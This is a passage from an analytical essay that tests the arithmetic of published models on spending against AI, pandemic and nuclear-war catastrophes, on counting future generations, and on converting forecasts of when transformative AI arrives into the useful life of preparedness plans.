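| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that part removed by one full year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk comes | 10 | 5–20 |

With the baseline inputs, the model's best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. A five-year horizon raises the share to 16.9%, and a 20-year horizon lowers it to 10.2% because people have longer to pay for the same protection. Across 10 million simulations, the best share averages 8.1%. The best share is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026).

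The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. At that value of life, removing the entire 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, and this spending removes only a third of it, worth about $33,000.

The likely reason is how the model treats the ten years. In Jones's approximation, spending is worthwhile if

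ξ × T × WTP > 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and WTP is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold. The condition includes T because setting aside 1% of income for ten years buys ten times as much safety as doing so for one year. But it also costs ten times as much, and the condition appears to leave that out. Counting both cancels T and gives 0.3, so the best choice on the baseline inputs is to spend nothing.

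Spending a more modest 1% of GDP a year could still be justified. Over ten years, that costs $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it removes at least 8.5% of a 1% risk. Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness implies it would remove only 3.3%, but that assumption is a guess, and a pessimistic one by Shulman and Thornley's standards. On that assumption, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost about $10 trillion, 25 times the price of Shulman and Thornley's whole package. No plausible change in the horizon or discount rate makes a comparable difference over a decade.

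### Why some estimates approach all of consumption

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports far larger amounts. It calculates the share of consumption a society would give up every year, forever, to be certain that transformative AI was safe. With a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year once AI runs the economy, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption, and avoiding certain extinction 100 years after AI takes control is worth 92%.

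These figures assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. In that case, the answer for an immediate risk follows a simple formula:

share given up = 1 − e^(−p(a + g/ρ))

The extinction risk is p, the growth rate is g and the discount rate is ρ. The constant a is the logarithm of today's consumption divided by the minimum needed to survive, and the published results imply that it is about 10.8. The formula makes it possible to change one assumption at a time, keeping the discount rate at 3%:

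| Risk avoided | Growth if AI is safe | Share given up each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 1.75% | 68% |
| 1% | 30% | 19% |
| 1% | 1.75% | 11% |

The size of the risk makes the most difference. Growiec and Prettner's example has ten times the risk in Jones's baseline. Their model also assumes that AI makes the survivors very rich, so more is lost if humanity goes extinct. The 1.75% in the table is their estimate of growth if humans stay in control.

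The unlimited horizon has a large effect only if growth is rapid, because most of the wealth then comes late. At a 3% discount rate, an endless future without growth is worth 33 undiscounted years, fewer than the 40 or so that the average American has left. Payments also continue forever, so a longer future raises the cost as well as the benefit. Without growth, the discount rate drops out of the formula.

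The value of a is more questionable. It implies that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. If the true ratio were 100, a would be 4.6, and the last row of the table would fall from 11% to 5%.

Even if correct, a figure of this kind would only be an upper limit on spending, because it is the most that people would pay to remove the risk completely. The model does not estimate how much any amount of spending would reduce the risk. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that the world invests far too little in AI safety follows only if more money would reduce the risk substantially. Jones's model is the better guide to how much to spend because it at least includes a guess about effectiveness.

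### Pandemic measures at six dollars a year

Short horizons weaken the case for large public spending least when the threat is a pandemic. The OECD's *The Economic Case for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2026) recommends that OECD countries, most of them rich, spend an average of almost 6 international dollars per person each year on disease surveillance, stockpiles and the ability to act early. International dollars adjust for differences in prices between countries.

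The OECD's analysis covers 51 countries and five types of outbreak, but only the early phase of each, before drugs or vaccines are available at scale. It therefore leaves out any later benefits of preparation. The OECD modelled eight measures that don't involve drugs, including hand hygiene, masks and physical distancing. Governments that introduce these measures early save more lives and disrupt the economy less than those that wait and then need lockdowns to regain control.

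*La OCDE insta a invertir en prevenir pandemias* (Monsivais Preciado, 2026), a newspaper report on the study, says a pandemic could cost up to 16% of GDP. Another, El Español's *Confiar únicamente en los confinamientos durante un brote pandémico provocaría caídas* (2026), reports GDP losses of up to 29% where countries rely on lockdowns alone and says simple measures can reduce deaths by 40%. The two GDP figures are upper limits, so multiplying either by the annual risk of a pandemic would overstate the expected loss.

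A rough calculation suggests why $6 is easy to justify. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that a pandemic starts and kills about 0.3% of the population, as Covid-19 did in the United States. If the measures prevent 40% of deaths, they lower each person's yearly risk of dying by 0.01 × 0.003 × 0.4, or about 1 in 83,000. At $10 million per life, this reduction is worth $120 per person each year, or 20 times the cost, before counting any economic loss.

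The 40% reduction is the weak point of this estimate, because people in an unprepared country would also wash their hands and wear masks, only later and with fewer supplies. Preparation therefore accounts for only part of the reduction, but a twentieth of it would be enough to break even. That fraction would be higher for poorer OECD members, which would use a lower value of life.

The time horizon has little effect on this calculation. If a government pays each year for that year's protection, the costs and benefits fall in the same year, so the result is the same over one year or fifty, whatever the discount rate. The horizon and discount rate do matter for anything the government must pay for in advance, such as a stockpile that lasts ten years.

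### A horizon of 1.6 million years

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), an article in the journal *Risks*, varies the horizon directly, but on a much longer scale. It estimates the benefit of halving all human-caused extinction risk from 2026 to 2125, counting future lives in full. The baseline horizon is 1.6 million years, roughly the time humanity has left if it lasts as long as *Homo erectus* did. The alternatives are 10,000, 50,000 and 370,000 years.

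For annual extinction risks between 0.07% and 1.5%, a range that the article derives from published expert opinions, halving the risk for a century adds 35 to 49 years to humanity's expected survival. The choice of horizon barely changes this result, which surprised the researchers. The explanation is fairly simple. If the annual risk is R, humanity survives for 1/R years on average. Halving the risk for 100 years prevents extinction with a probability of about 50R, and 50R × 1/R is 50 years whatever R is. More exactly, the gain is

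(1 − e^(−50R)) / R

which gives 49 years at the low end of the range and 35 at the high end.

At these risks, humanity would last between about 70 and 1,400 years on average, so a horizon of 10,000 years includes nearly all of the gain, but a horizon of the length governments use would not. Counting only the first 100 years reduces the gain from 49 years to 1.8 at the low end of the risk range, and from 35 to 18 at the high end. The finding is therefore not evidence that short and long horizons give similar answers.

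For much smaller risks, the stability comes partly from the method. The article's authors acknowledge that they count only futures in which extinction happens within the horizon. With an annual risk of one in 10 million, counting all futures would give a gain of about 0.05 years over a 10,000-year horizon and about 7 years over a 1.6-million-year horizon.

The money values are less stable. The article gives the benefit as $1,315–1,831 trillion in one place and $3,582–4,988 trillion in another. Multiplying the life-years saved by the article's figure for world GDP per person, about $13,100, gives $3,900–5,400 trillion, which is closer to the second range. The benefit also falls as the discount rate rises. The researchers could test only very low rates, because rates above 0.0001% produced negative benefits for some levels of risk. They attribute this to the very long horizon and the way they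 cut it off.

Ordinary discounting doesn't cause this problem if all futures count. At a 3% discount rate, the gain of 35 to 49 years shrinks to between 0.4 and 4.3 years of world output. World output is about $117 trillion a year, so even the lower figure is worth more than $40 trillion. Discounting also reverses the order, so that the benefit is larger when the annual risk is high, because most of the extra years then come early. When the risk is low, most of them come centuries from now.

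*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* includes no costs and assumes that someone can halve the risk. Like Growiec and Prettner's figures, its results estimate what safety would be worth. A government can't use them to decide on a programme without knowing what the programme would achieve.

### How effective the spending has to be

At $10 million per life, every $1,000 that a government spends per person has to lower that person's chance of dying by 0.01 percentage points. This makes it possible to compare what the proposals need with what their supporters assume. The figures cover ten years without discounting, and the first row uses the illustrative pandemic above:

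| Proposal | Cost per person | Reduction needed | Reduction assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic measures, $6 a year | $60 | 0.0006 points | 0.012 points |
| US package, $400 billion | $1,200 | 0.012 points | 0.055 points |
| AI safety, 1% of GDP a year | $8,500 | 0.085 points | 0.033 points |
| AI safety, 15.8% of GDP a year | $134,000 | 1.34 points | 0.33 points |

The pandemic measures and the US package both pass with a horizon of ten years or less. Discounting at 7%, with all the costs at the start and all the benefits at the end, would roughly double the risk reduction they need, but both would still pass. With that discounting, the pandemic measures would need to be only a tenth as effective as assumed, and the US package about half as effective. Spending 1% of GDP on AI safety would pass only with better results than Jones's baseline allows, and the last proposal would fail even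 if it eliminated the entire 1% risk.

Evidence about effectiveness is also easier to get for pandemics than for the other dangers. Smaller outbreaks are frequent, so researchers can observe how well surveillance and early action work, although a much deadlier disease might spread differently. Researchers have no similar way to test whether arms control has lowered the chance of a nuclear war by a tenth of a percentage point.

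Cheap preparations pass this test easily. The $100 million plan in the earlier example would be worth its cost to the United States if it saved just ten expected American lives. It saves 50,000 expected lives worldwide in its first year, so a one-year horizon would be enough if at least one in 5,000 of those lives were American. The length of the horizon matters only when the plan competes with other good uses of the same money.

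## What changes when future generations are counted?

A food plan that works for only 20 years could benefit people who live thousands of years later if it prevents a permanent collapse of civilisation. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* begins with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all future lives.

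An estimate that counts future generations treats a preparedness measure as effective for a short period but counts its benefits with no fixed end date. Even a small rate of pure time preference would give the distant future almost no weight, so analysts who count future generations usually set the rate to zero. The result then depends mostly on how likely a permanent loss is and how long humanity would otherwise last.

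### From a famine to a permanent loss

A plan preserves part of the long-term future only if four things are true:

- the catastrophe comes while the plan still works
- without the plan, civilisation would collapse or suffer other serious damage
- it would never fully recover
- the plan prevents at least part of that loss

In the resilient-food paper, Denkenberger and colleagues have evidence other than opinion only for the probability of nuclear war, from the study of false alarms and the decades without a nuclear war. The survey model takes the other two estimates from its questionnaire, which asked for a single percentage for the loss of humanity's potential after a full-scale nuclear war and for the share of that loss that preparation would avert. Sandberg's model uses his own judgement for both.

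An earlier version of the model covered only the probability that civilisation would collapse and the probability that it would not recover. Denkenberger and colleagues then realised that a war could do lasting damage in other ways. Survivors might fail to rebuild industry because the easily reached fuels and minerals are gone, or because people no longer trust each other. A natural disaster might kill off a population that had stayed weak for too long. Even without a collapse, the trauma of war could make global totalitarianism more likely, or worse values could become permanent in advanced AI.

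A single percentage covers all of these routes but doesn't show how the respondents reached it. A loss of 42% could mean a 60% chance of collapse and, if that happens, a 70% chance of never recovering. It could also mean that civilisation doesn't collapse but becomes much worse.

These are the mean estimates of the share of future value lost:

| | Survey | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war | 42% | 7% |
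| Sudden 10% fall in world harvests | 13% | 0.03% |

The survey model's estimates for nuclear war range from 1% to 90%, so the average of 42% doesn't reflect a consensus. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has estimated 30%. For the smaller harvest failures, the survey and Sandberg differ by a factor of more than 400. When multiplied by the annual risks, the survey's figures make these failures a greater threat to the long-term future than nuclear war, with an expected loss of 0.39% of future value a year compared with 0.25%. On Sandberg's figures, nuclear war is the greater threat by a factor of about 130.

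Sandberg's pattern is easier to believe. One of the questionnaire's examples of a smaller failure was an eruption like the one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816, and civilisation recovered from that. A similar shock today could lead to a nuclear war, but such shocks would have to do so often for the average loss to be 13%.

The survey's figures also fit poorly with another estimate in the same paper. If the two yearly losses continued for a century, they would remove 47% of future value. For its comparison with AI safety, the paper puts existential risk from all causes over the next century at 16%. The gap suggests that the survey answers are too high, although the two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because a partial loss need not count as an existential catastrophe.

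### If the risk never falls

How much a given share of the future is worth depends on how long the future would be. Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski proposed a simple model of this, which Thorstad extended. Each century that humanity survives has the value v, and each carries the same extinction risk r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

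At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later risks. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. If humanity survives, it gains the value of this century plus the whole future after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The measure is therefore worth

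f × r × v/r = f × v

The level of risk cancels out, much as it did in the estimate with a horizon of 1.6 million years. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A measure that lowers risk only in this century is worth at most one century.

As in the paradox of doom, cutting risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the lasting risk is high. A cut from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while a cut from 2% to 1% is worth half a century.

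In the survey model, preparing for nuclear war preserves 1.5% of future value. At a lasting risk of 20% per century, that is worth six years of civilisation, or 48 billion years of life for a population of 8 billion. The benefit to people alive at the time is smaller but still large. If the war would starve 5 billion people and the preparation saved 30% of them, it would save 180 million expected lives, or 5.4 billion years of life at 30 years each. Counting future generations then adds about nine times as much benefit as the present generation receives. At a lasting risk of 0.1% per century, the same 1.5% is worth 15 centuries of civilisation, and future generations would account for almost all of the value.

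Thorstad shows the same effect in an estimate that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published in 2017. They considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. Thorstad added the other extinction risks and let the programme work for only one century. With one of the original methods for estimating biological risk, the results are:

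| | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18–50 |
| Total extinction risk of 1% per century | $1,800–5,000 |
| Total extinction risk of 20% per century | $35,000–100,000 |

Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so some might still fund the programme at the higher risk, but a donor who can save a year of life for about $100 through global health charities would not.

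Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people could be alive and live better. The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth, in present-day centuries, if value grows in proportion to time or to its square:

| Risk per century | No growth | In proportion to time | With the square of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |

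Population growth adds least when extinction risk is high, because humanity probably won't last long enough to benefit from it. Continued growth is also far from certain, since demographic models project that the world's population will eventually shrink. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) use standard population models to dispute that preventing extinction should be the top priority, even for donors who give future generations equal weight.

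### If the danger is temporary

Preparing now could again be very valuable if the risk is high today but will fall to a low level later. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous phase the "time of perils", when people have the technology to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it.

Suppose that the risk is r in each of the next N centuries and s in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

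f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term covers the dangerous period and is never more than f × v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of the safe future. For a 10% cut in a risk of 20%, the total value in centuries is:

| Length of the danger | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
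| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

Preparedness therefore has a very large value only if the danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend has good reason to spend heavily on surviving it. If the danger lasted a year, almost no amount of spending would keep them alive.

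Muñoz Morán's report for the research group Rethink Priorities, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, models risk by the year instead of by the century, which suits short-lived preparations better. In one example, the extinction risk is 0.22% a year for a century, or about 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for five years adds the equivalent of 28.6 years at today's value, counted over 10,000 years. If the risk stayed at 0.22% forever, the same measure would add 2.5 years. A new technology might also bring a second dangerous period, but with the report's default inputs this lowers the value of reducing risk by only about a quarter.

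*High risk, low reward* examines three reasons to expect a large fall in risk and finds none of them strong enough. One is that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. But a country with 5% of the world's people already has 5% of humanity's stake in survival, so a world government would have at most 20 times as much at stake. That is far smaller than the 2,000-fold reduction needed to cut risk from 20% per century to 0.01%.

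Growing wealth is another reason the risk might fall. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. If they spend enough, the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the main risks come from technology, such as engineered pathogens and AI, rather than from consumption. Safety research can also create risks, since technology that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also send one towards it. And each country would prefer to let others pay for safety that benefits everyone.

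Settling other planets, the third reason, would protect people mainly from natural disasters. Ord estimates that these pose a risk of one in 10,000 this century, out of a total of one in six. A hostile AI or a deliberately spread disease could reach a colony on Mars, and humanity won't be spread across distant stars for many millennia.

These objections show that a large fall in risk needs an argument, but so does a permanently high risk. Humans have existed for some 3,000 centuries, which would be practically impossible if the risk had always been 20% per century. Anyone who accepts that figure must think the risk rose recently, which shows that it can change again. Thorstad also leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting one authority in charge of managing all the risks.

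Even a small chance that risk will later fall can make reducing it now much more valuable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% forever. The 10% cut is then worth 1.7 centuries on average, 17 times its value if risk were certain to stay at 20%.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* takes this reasoning much further. It accepts that the remaining risks might make preventing extinction 100 times less valuable, but argues that this hardly matters because a 0.01% chance of a future with 10^52 happy people still gives 10^48 expected people. The multiplication is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the 0.01%. Someone who gave that future a chance of 10^−40 would expect a trillion people, and no available evidence can settle which probability is better.

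The reply in *Extinction risk and longtermism* is more modest. Even a constant risk could be much lower than the 0.1% a year in the Stern Review, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng considers at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, humanity can expect to last 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 and 10,000. A known risk of 0.018% would give the same expectation. Uncertainty therefore makes the expected future longer, just as uncertainty about a discount rate favours the lower rates. Under a constant risk, however, the longer expected future adds nothing to the value of a measure that removes a given fraction of this century's risk. It adds value only to measures that remove a fixed number of percentage points, which may better describe a plan for one particular catastrophe.

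### Reaching safe AI or other planets

In an online discussion, Denkenberger applied the idea of a falling risk to nuclear war. If the extinction risk is 0.1% a year, humanity lasts 1,000 years on average, and halving the risk permanently adds only another 1,000. But with safe AI or settlements across the galaxy, humanity might last for billions of years. A civilisation that collapsed might never achieve either, so Denkenberger counts part of that longer future as a benefit of preventing the collapse.

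Another participant pointed out that the value of the food plan then depends on somebody later developing safe AI, or greatly lowering the risk in some other way. A donor should therefore compare the plan with paying for AI safety directly.

The reply shows that an estimate has to include how far a war lowers the chance of eventually reaching safety, though it doesn't refute Denkenberger's argument. If that chance is 50% without a war and 40% after one, the war destroys a fifth of the future's expected value. For the loss to match the survey's 42%, the chance would have to fall from 50% to 29%, and to match Sandberg's 7%, it would have to fall to 46.5%. On this view, a collapse lasting a few centuries would do little permanent harm if the rebuilt civilisation had as good a chance of reaching safety as ours.

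### Where should the counting stop?

Analysts who distrust such long forecasts can stop counting at a fixed date. By default, Rethink Priorities' model comparing global health, animal welfare and existential risk excludes everything after the year 3023 because the distant future is extremely uncertain. The model also limits the population before that date to what the Earth can support. In the model, projects change the level of risk for only a few decades, so nearly all of their long-term value comes from getting humanity safely through that time.

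The thousand-year cut-off removes much more value if the risk falls over time. If the risk stays at 0.22% a year, the next thousand years contain 89% of humanity's expected future. In Muñoz Morán's example of a falling risk, they contain only 15%, so the cut-off reduces the value of halving the risk for five years from 28.6 years to 4.3. An analyst who adopts the cut-off therefore largely sides with those who expect the risk to last, without arguing for that view.

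Users of the model can choose a later date, in which case it simulates people spreading through the galaxy in all directions. The results then depend mainly on how fast people expand and when they go extinct. Rethink Priorities found that 150,000 simulations were too few to give a stable average. The average changed between positive and negative from one run to the next, partly because a project can accidentally raise the risk, and it became stable only after billions of simulations. Denkenberger and colleagues also regard predictions about the distant future as their largest source of uncertainty, and they suggest that later work could estimate the value of resilient foods over less than 1,000 years.

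Muñoz Morán instead limits the period of effectiveness, which is how long a measure keeps reducing the risk, but not the evaluation period. The report suggests that a measure is unlikely to keep reducing the risk for more than 50 years, because political and technological changes weaken its effect and somebody else will probably take a similar step eventually. A measure that lowers extinction risk by one part in 10,000 for five years adds the equivalent of about four hours of present-day civilisation if the danger is permanent, and three days if the danger passes. If the danger passes and the value of the future also grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space, the measure adds 55,000 years. If the measure lasted 50 years, each of these figures would be about ten times as large.

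In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Vasco Grilo expects the benefits of work against extinction to disappear within years or decades, as the measurable effects of health projects do. Preventing extinction in 2049 would mainly raise the chance of slightly better futures, such as one in which the last human dies in 2050, and would hardly raise the chance of an enormously valuable one. Grilo therefore likes the 3023 cut-off.

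But the effect of preventing extinction doesn't fade the way a health project's does. Humanity's chance of being alive in the year 3000 is the product of its chances of surviving each year until then. Removing a 1% risk of extinction next year therefore raises the chance that humanity is alive in 2030 by about 1%, and the chance for 3000 by the same proportion. The effect would fade only if surviving next year made extinction in later years more likely.

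That can happen when a measure only postpones a danger. If two rivals put off a war for a year and then fight it, next year's risk rises by as much as this year's fell. Deflecting an asteroid is different, because the same asteroid won't return a year later. A famine plan is more like the asteroid case. Once sunlight and harvests return, the people it kept alive no longer face that famine, though they could still face another war.

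Grilo's claim is more plausible for a collapse from which people would have recovered. Suppose that a collapse has a 95% chance of lasting 300 years and a 5% chance of being permanent, and that the collapsed years are worth nothing. If civilisation would otherwise have lasted 100,000 years, the expected loss is 285 years from the temporary collapse and 5,000 from the permanent one. With a cut-off after 1,000 years, the permanent case contributes only 50 years, and the temporary one accounts for 85% of the loss. Analysts then mainly need to know how fast societies rebuild, for which there is some historical evidence. Without the cut-off, the estimate depends almost entirely on the 5% chance of permanent collapse, for which they have little besides expert opinion.

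## How does the uncertain arrival of transformative AI shorten the horizon?

In an online discussion, David Denkenberger gave AI as one reason for counting only about 20 years of benefits from resilient foods. If AI comes soon, nuclear war will threaten people for fewer years. In the resilient-food paper, Denkenberger and colleagues make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human tasks at least as well as people can. They expect AGI to cut short the usefulness of resilient foods, either by destroying humanity or by bringing far better technology for withstanding a loss of sunlight.

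Either outcome has the same effect on the estimate, because any benefit from the plan after AI arrives counts as zero. A plan might keep some of its value in a world with advanced AI, so this assumption gives an upper bound on how much AI's arrival could shorten the horizon.

### Adding an arrival rate

Suppose that transformative AI has a constant yearly chance a of arriving if it hasn't arrived before. This rate joins the annual risk p and the lapse rate w in the denominator of the earlier formula:

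chance of use = p / (p + w + a)

If p is 0.5% and w is 5%, the $100 million preparation has a 9.1% chance of being used. An arrival rate of 10% a year for transformative AI lowers that chance to 0.5/15.5, or 3.2%, and raises the cost per expected life saved from $110 to $310.

A rate of 10% a year means a median arrival about seven years from now, with a 14% chance that AI takes more than 20 years. Its effect depends heavily on how long the plan would otherwise have lasted:

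| Average life of the plan | Chance of use without AI | With a 10% arrival rate | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.5% | 1.1% | 77% |
| 10 years | 4.8% | 2.4% | 51% |
| 20 years | 9.1% | 3.2% | 35% |
| 75 years | 27% | 4.2% | 15% |

Long-lived preparations lose the most value, because most of their benefit would come in years when AI has probably already arrived. Without AI, a plan that lasts 75 years is worth three times as much as one that lasts 20. At a 10% arrival rate, it is worth only 1.3 times as much, and even a plan that never wore out would have just a 4.8% chance of being used. Someone who expects AI this soon therefore has little reason to decide between Denkenberger's 20-year horizon and Sandberg's 75-year one.

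A flat percentage deduction for AI treats plans of different lengths inconsistently, because it implies a different arrival rate for each. One model for dividing donations among causes takes 40% off several of them, including biosecurity and nuclear risk, a figure chosen after informally asking several people. For a plan with an average life of 20 years, a 40% deduction implies that AI arrives at a rate of 3.7% a year. For a three-year plan it implies 23%, and for a 75-year plan only 1.2%.

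An analyst can calculate a constant yearly chance of arrival from a median arrival date. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a 2022 essay, does this for two forecasts from that year. If there is a 50% chance of arrival within 18 years, the yearly chance x satisfies (1 − x)^18 = 0.5, so x is 3.8%. A median 37 years away gives 1.9%. In the example, these rates would lower the chance of use to 5.4% and 6.8%, respectively. The forecasts are now out of date, but the conversion works for any median.

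### Why a median date is the wrong input

The essay calls a constant rate naive because it makes arrival most likely in the first year and less likely in each later one. But a forecaster with a median of 2040 may think AI is much more likely to come in the late 2030s than next year. The essay recommends tracking, for each year, the probability that no major change has happened yet.

For preparedness, the method is to give each year of the plan's life a weight equal to the probability that AI is still absent, and then add up the weights. The total is the expected number of useful years. Suppose that a forecaster gives AI a 55% chance of arriving in year 5, a 25% chance of arriving in year 15 and a 20% chance of arriving after year 20. A plan that would otherwise work for exactly 20 years then has

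0.55 × 5 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.20 × 20 = 10.5

expected useful years. The median arrival is in year 5, and an analyst who stopped counting there would lose more than half of the benefit. At 50,000 expected lives a year, the $100 million preparation costs $190 per life over 10.5 years but $400 over five. The late arrivals contribute four of the 10.5 years, although the forecaster considers them the least likely outcome.

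Using the median arrival date can also make the deduction too small. Suppose AI has a 40% chance of arriving in year 5 of a 20-year plan and otherwise arrives after the plan ends. The median is then beyond the end of the plan, so an analyst who used only the median would deduct nothing, even though the plan has 14 expected useful years.

A forum commenter used similar reasoning against advice to discount heavily any plan that takes more than a few years. If AGI has only a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, the commenter argued, plans that need 15 years or more should lose only 25% of their value. This is right for a project whose whole benefit comes in 2040. A food plan that is ready now loses less over the same period, because AI is less likely to have arrived in the early years. If the 25% is spread evenly over 15 years, the plan keeps an expected 13.1 years of benefit, a loss of about 13%.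 Benefits after 2040 need a larger deduction as the chance that AI has arrived grows. Another commenter gave the example of a technology that takes 30 years to have any effect, which would be less than half as important if the median arrival is 20 years away.

The podcast interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists using point estimates and ignoring error bars among the common mistakes in forecasting AGI. Ord thinks transformative AI is probably a decade away, but argues for "broad timelines", which spread the probability over a wide range of dates. The wide range especially matters for preparedness because a plan produces its value in the years before AI arrives, so scenarios where AI arrives late account for a larger share of the plan's expected value than their probability alone would suggest.

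### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Some forecasts shortened sharply in the autumn of 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) recalled expecting, earlier that year, that superintelligence would take at least most of a decade. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's reasons included AI's rapid gains in mathematics and a report by METR, an independent evaluator that had spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because the company used AI in its own research.

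The METR report also changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed models of AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as they now infer from METR's findings.

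Later in November, Patel (2026) hosted two forecasters in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagree about how soon AI could rapidly improve itself until it surpasses every human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of this happening before 2029 above 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at about 20%, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040. They differ mainly over whether AI could enormously speed up AI research without more computing power or real-world data.

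The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports later dates from a survey of AI experts in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047.

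These dates look earlier than they are, because they leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying by 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is close to 2057. (This is approximate, because it combines the medians of separate answers.)

The panel's dates may need to be earlier, partly because the experts answered before the summer's and autumn's advances. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, while experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months mostly took between six and 18 months. These results make the panel's distribution a better guide to how late transformative AI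 could arrive than to its most likely arrival date, although underestimating progress over 18 months doesn't prove that a forecast for 2050 is wrong by the same proportion.

### Forecasts of different events

These forecasts cover several different events. The AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher would automate work in one field, while Erdil's 2040 date is for full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

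In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to assuming that the other milestones must soon follow the first. METR's evidence is about automating AI research. People with longer timelines often accept that AI research could be automated soon, but they expect later progress to depend on collecting data in other fields. METR's report doesn't address that disagreement.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the development of a capable system from its impact on the physical world, the point at which humans can no longer change the outcome, and human extinction. A food plan becomes unnecessary only when AI has changed the physical world, for example by making it possible to feed everyone without sunlight. An AI that can design such a food system in 2028 won't have built it by then. A commenter on the GiveWell essay similarly argued that AI might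 not significantly affect poor countries until years after it arrives. If a plan is needed until five years after the forecast event, those five years count as useful unless AI destroys humanity in the meantime.

The forecasts also rest on different assumptions about policy. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. An analyst who gives such a slowdown a 30% chance, and thinks it would prevent arrival before 2028, should reduce a 50% forecast of arrival before that year to 35%.

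### The example under four forecasts

Most of these forecasts give only one or two points on a distribution, so converting them into useful years requires assumptions. For the expert panel, the calculation uses the overall probabilities above and spreads the probability evenly between the dates. For Erdil, it uses a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2040, then continues at about 4% a year. This treats Erdil's two answers as if they were about the same event.

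Patel gives no percentage for 2030, so the third case assumes a 70% chance by the end of that year and 4% a year afterwards. The fourth takes 50% before 2028, the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues give, and then assumes a rate of 20% a year. Every case starts at the end of 2026, and the costs are for the preparation that would otherwise work for exactly 20 years:

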